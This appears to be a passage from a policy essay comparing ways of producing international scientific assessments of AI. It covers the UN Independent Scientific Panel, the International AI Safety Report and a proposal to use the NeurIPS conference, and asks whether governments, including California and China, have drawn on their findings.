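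Whether the missing report matters depends on what governments would have done with it. At best, they would have approved a common text and found it hard to disown later. At worst, they would have argued about the timetable for years, as IPCC members have since 2024, and the American vote makes this outcome easier to imagine. A slow report would still suit findings that change slowly, such as how to measure harm or which institutions help countries benefit from AI, because governments could finish negotiating these findings before they went out of date.

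A year after the two-report proposal, one of the institutions behind it suggested keeping everything in one body. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes that working groups of scientists publish every six months and that a council of states approve only the annual report. The risk is that a government would fight in the council against a finding that had already been public for months, and that everyone could then compare the scientists' version with the diplomats'. That might embarrass the diplomats into leaving the science alone or persuade them to control the working groups.

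The UN Panel's first year suggests that a body with wide membership can work quickly. Its forty members, from five regions, met in March and published in July. They gave up outside review and a clear record of their disagreements, though more staff and better rules could restore much of that. One body can't easily get formal agreement from governments in four months, even with a voting rule that prevents a single state from blocking it.

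### Could a scientific conference do it?

Bommasani's 2025 proposal would make the NeurIPS conference responsible for forming a scientific consensus. NeurIPS drew over 16,000 people in person in 2024, and its online reviewing system could let others take part remotely, including researchers who can't get visas.

He finds each alternative unsuitable. The Safety Report already takes a team of over a hundred people many months. The AI summits attract ministers, but the summits' purpose changes with elections. At the time of the 2023 summit in Britain, the American vice-president Kamala Harris spoke of addressing the full range of AI risks. In 2025 her successor, J.D. Vance, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about opportunity. Advisory groups chosen by the UN include far fewer scientists than a conference does.

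Bommasani also argues that parallel efforts usually help when researchers are gathering evidence but can harm consensus, because each group may settle on a different view. This objection to having two bodies is stronger if they negotiate conclusions than if they only report what studies show, and the existing reports do some of both.

NeurIPS would be a legitimate venue by Bommasani's definition, since the participants are experts and many can join. A health minister in Uganda might disagree, because the conference draws people who work in AI. It therefore over-represents countries and companies with large AI workforces and under-represents teachers, doctors and labour economists. Bommasani accepts that industry has a large presence among the conference's attendees, leaders and funders, and thinks the conference could manage this as it manages conflicts in peer review. But thousands of others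 can replace a reviewer who steps aside from one paper, whereas finding people without a conflict is much harder when the question is whether to regulate the whole industry, since many attendees work in it.

The conference would be better at measuring opinion than at representing the world. It could ask thousands of researchers how likely they think a claim is to be true, and publish the answers by field and employer. Either assessment body could then use the results to show how much experts disagree, which the UN Panel's "broad consensus" does not show. The conference could repeat the poll quickly every year, and nobody would have to negotiate a common text.

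### Have governments used the findings?

The Global Dialogue gave governments their first chance to respond to the UN Panel in public. All 193 member states could attend, and the Panel presented its report to the full meeting. The co-chairs refused to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise their evidence. The EU's representative called for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The US representative, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. The United States had voted against the Panel but still took part in the Dialogue, to which the Panel reports.

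On 23 July, experts and officials discussed the outcome at a closed forum, which Tanner and colleagues summarise without naming the speakers. Some said that the report had given the UN an account of AI that went beyond capacity-building to safety and security, and several saw the Dialogue as a real opportunity for developing countries. Others found the discussion abstract. The Panel could also lose its main audience while it still has members and a duty to report, because its members serve for three years but the Dialogue is due to meet only once more, in May 2027.

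Evidence of influence on law is stronger for the Safety Report, which has existed for longer. According to the same summary, the incident-reporting provisions of SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, cover four categories of risk and draw on both the state's expert report and the Safety Report. Participants said that the Safety Report's division of risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appears in Chinese AI law and shapes work on tracking those risks. These are anonymous remarks from one meeting, and they need checking against the drafting records. If they are right, California and China have both used an assessment that the US federal government declined to support.

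In both cases lawmakers seem to have borrowed risk categories, which stay useful for years. A benchmark score would have been out of date before the law took effect. Fast updates may matter more to regulators and safety institutes, which make decisions about particular models, than to legislatures. A body that wants to influence laws should probably change its categories as rarely as it can.

The UN Panel's September brief is harder to judge. The day it came out, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under "human direction, insight and control", dpa-AFX reported. Guterres welcomed both documents and noted the call to explore an international institution that could set standards and convene governments when AI crosses certain thresholds. The brief is unlikely to have produced the declaration, since diplomats must have agreed on most of the text before the brief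 was public. Concern about the summer's incidents may have prompted both.

At a session on the Safety Report in February 2026, Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, compared AI to aviation, saying that Singapore builds no aircraft but can't run an airport without knowing that other people's aircraft are safe. She warned that badly aimed rules give citizens a false promise of protection. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who advised on the report, both saw a missing step between evidence and legislation. Bengio suggested that scientists could describe several policy options and their likely consequences, and leave the choice to governments.

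Including policy options would make the report more relevant but could make it less legitimate, since whoever draws up the list can leave an option out. Governments could reduce this risk by proposing the options themselves and asking the scientists only about the consequences. Small countries would then help choose the questions but have no power over the answers, which is close to what developing countries wanted in the UN negotiations.
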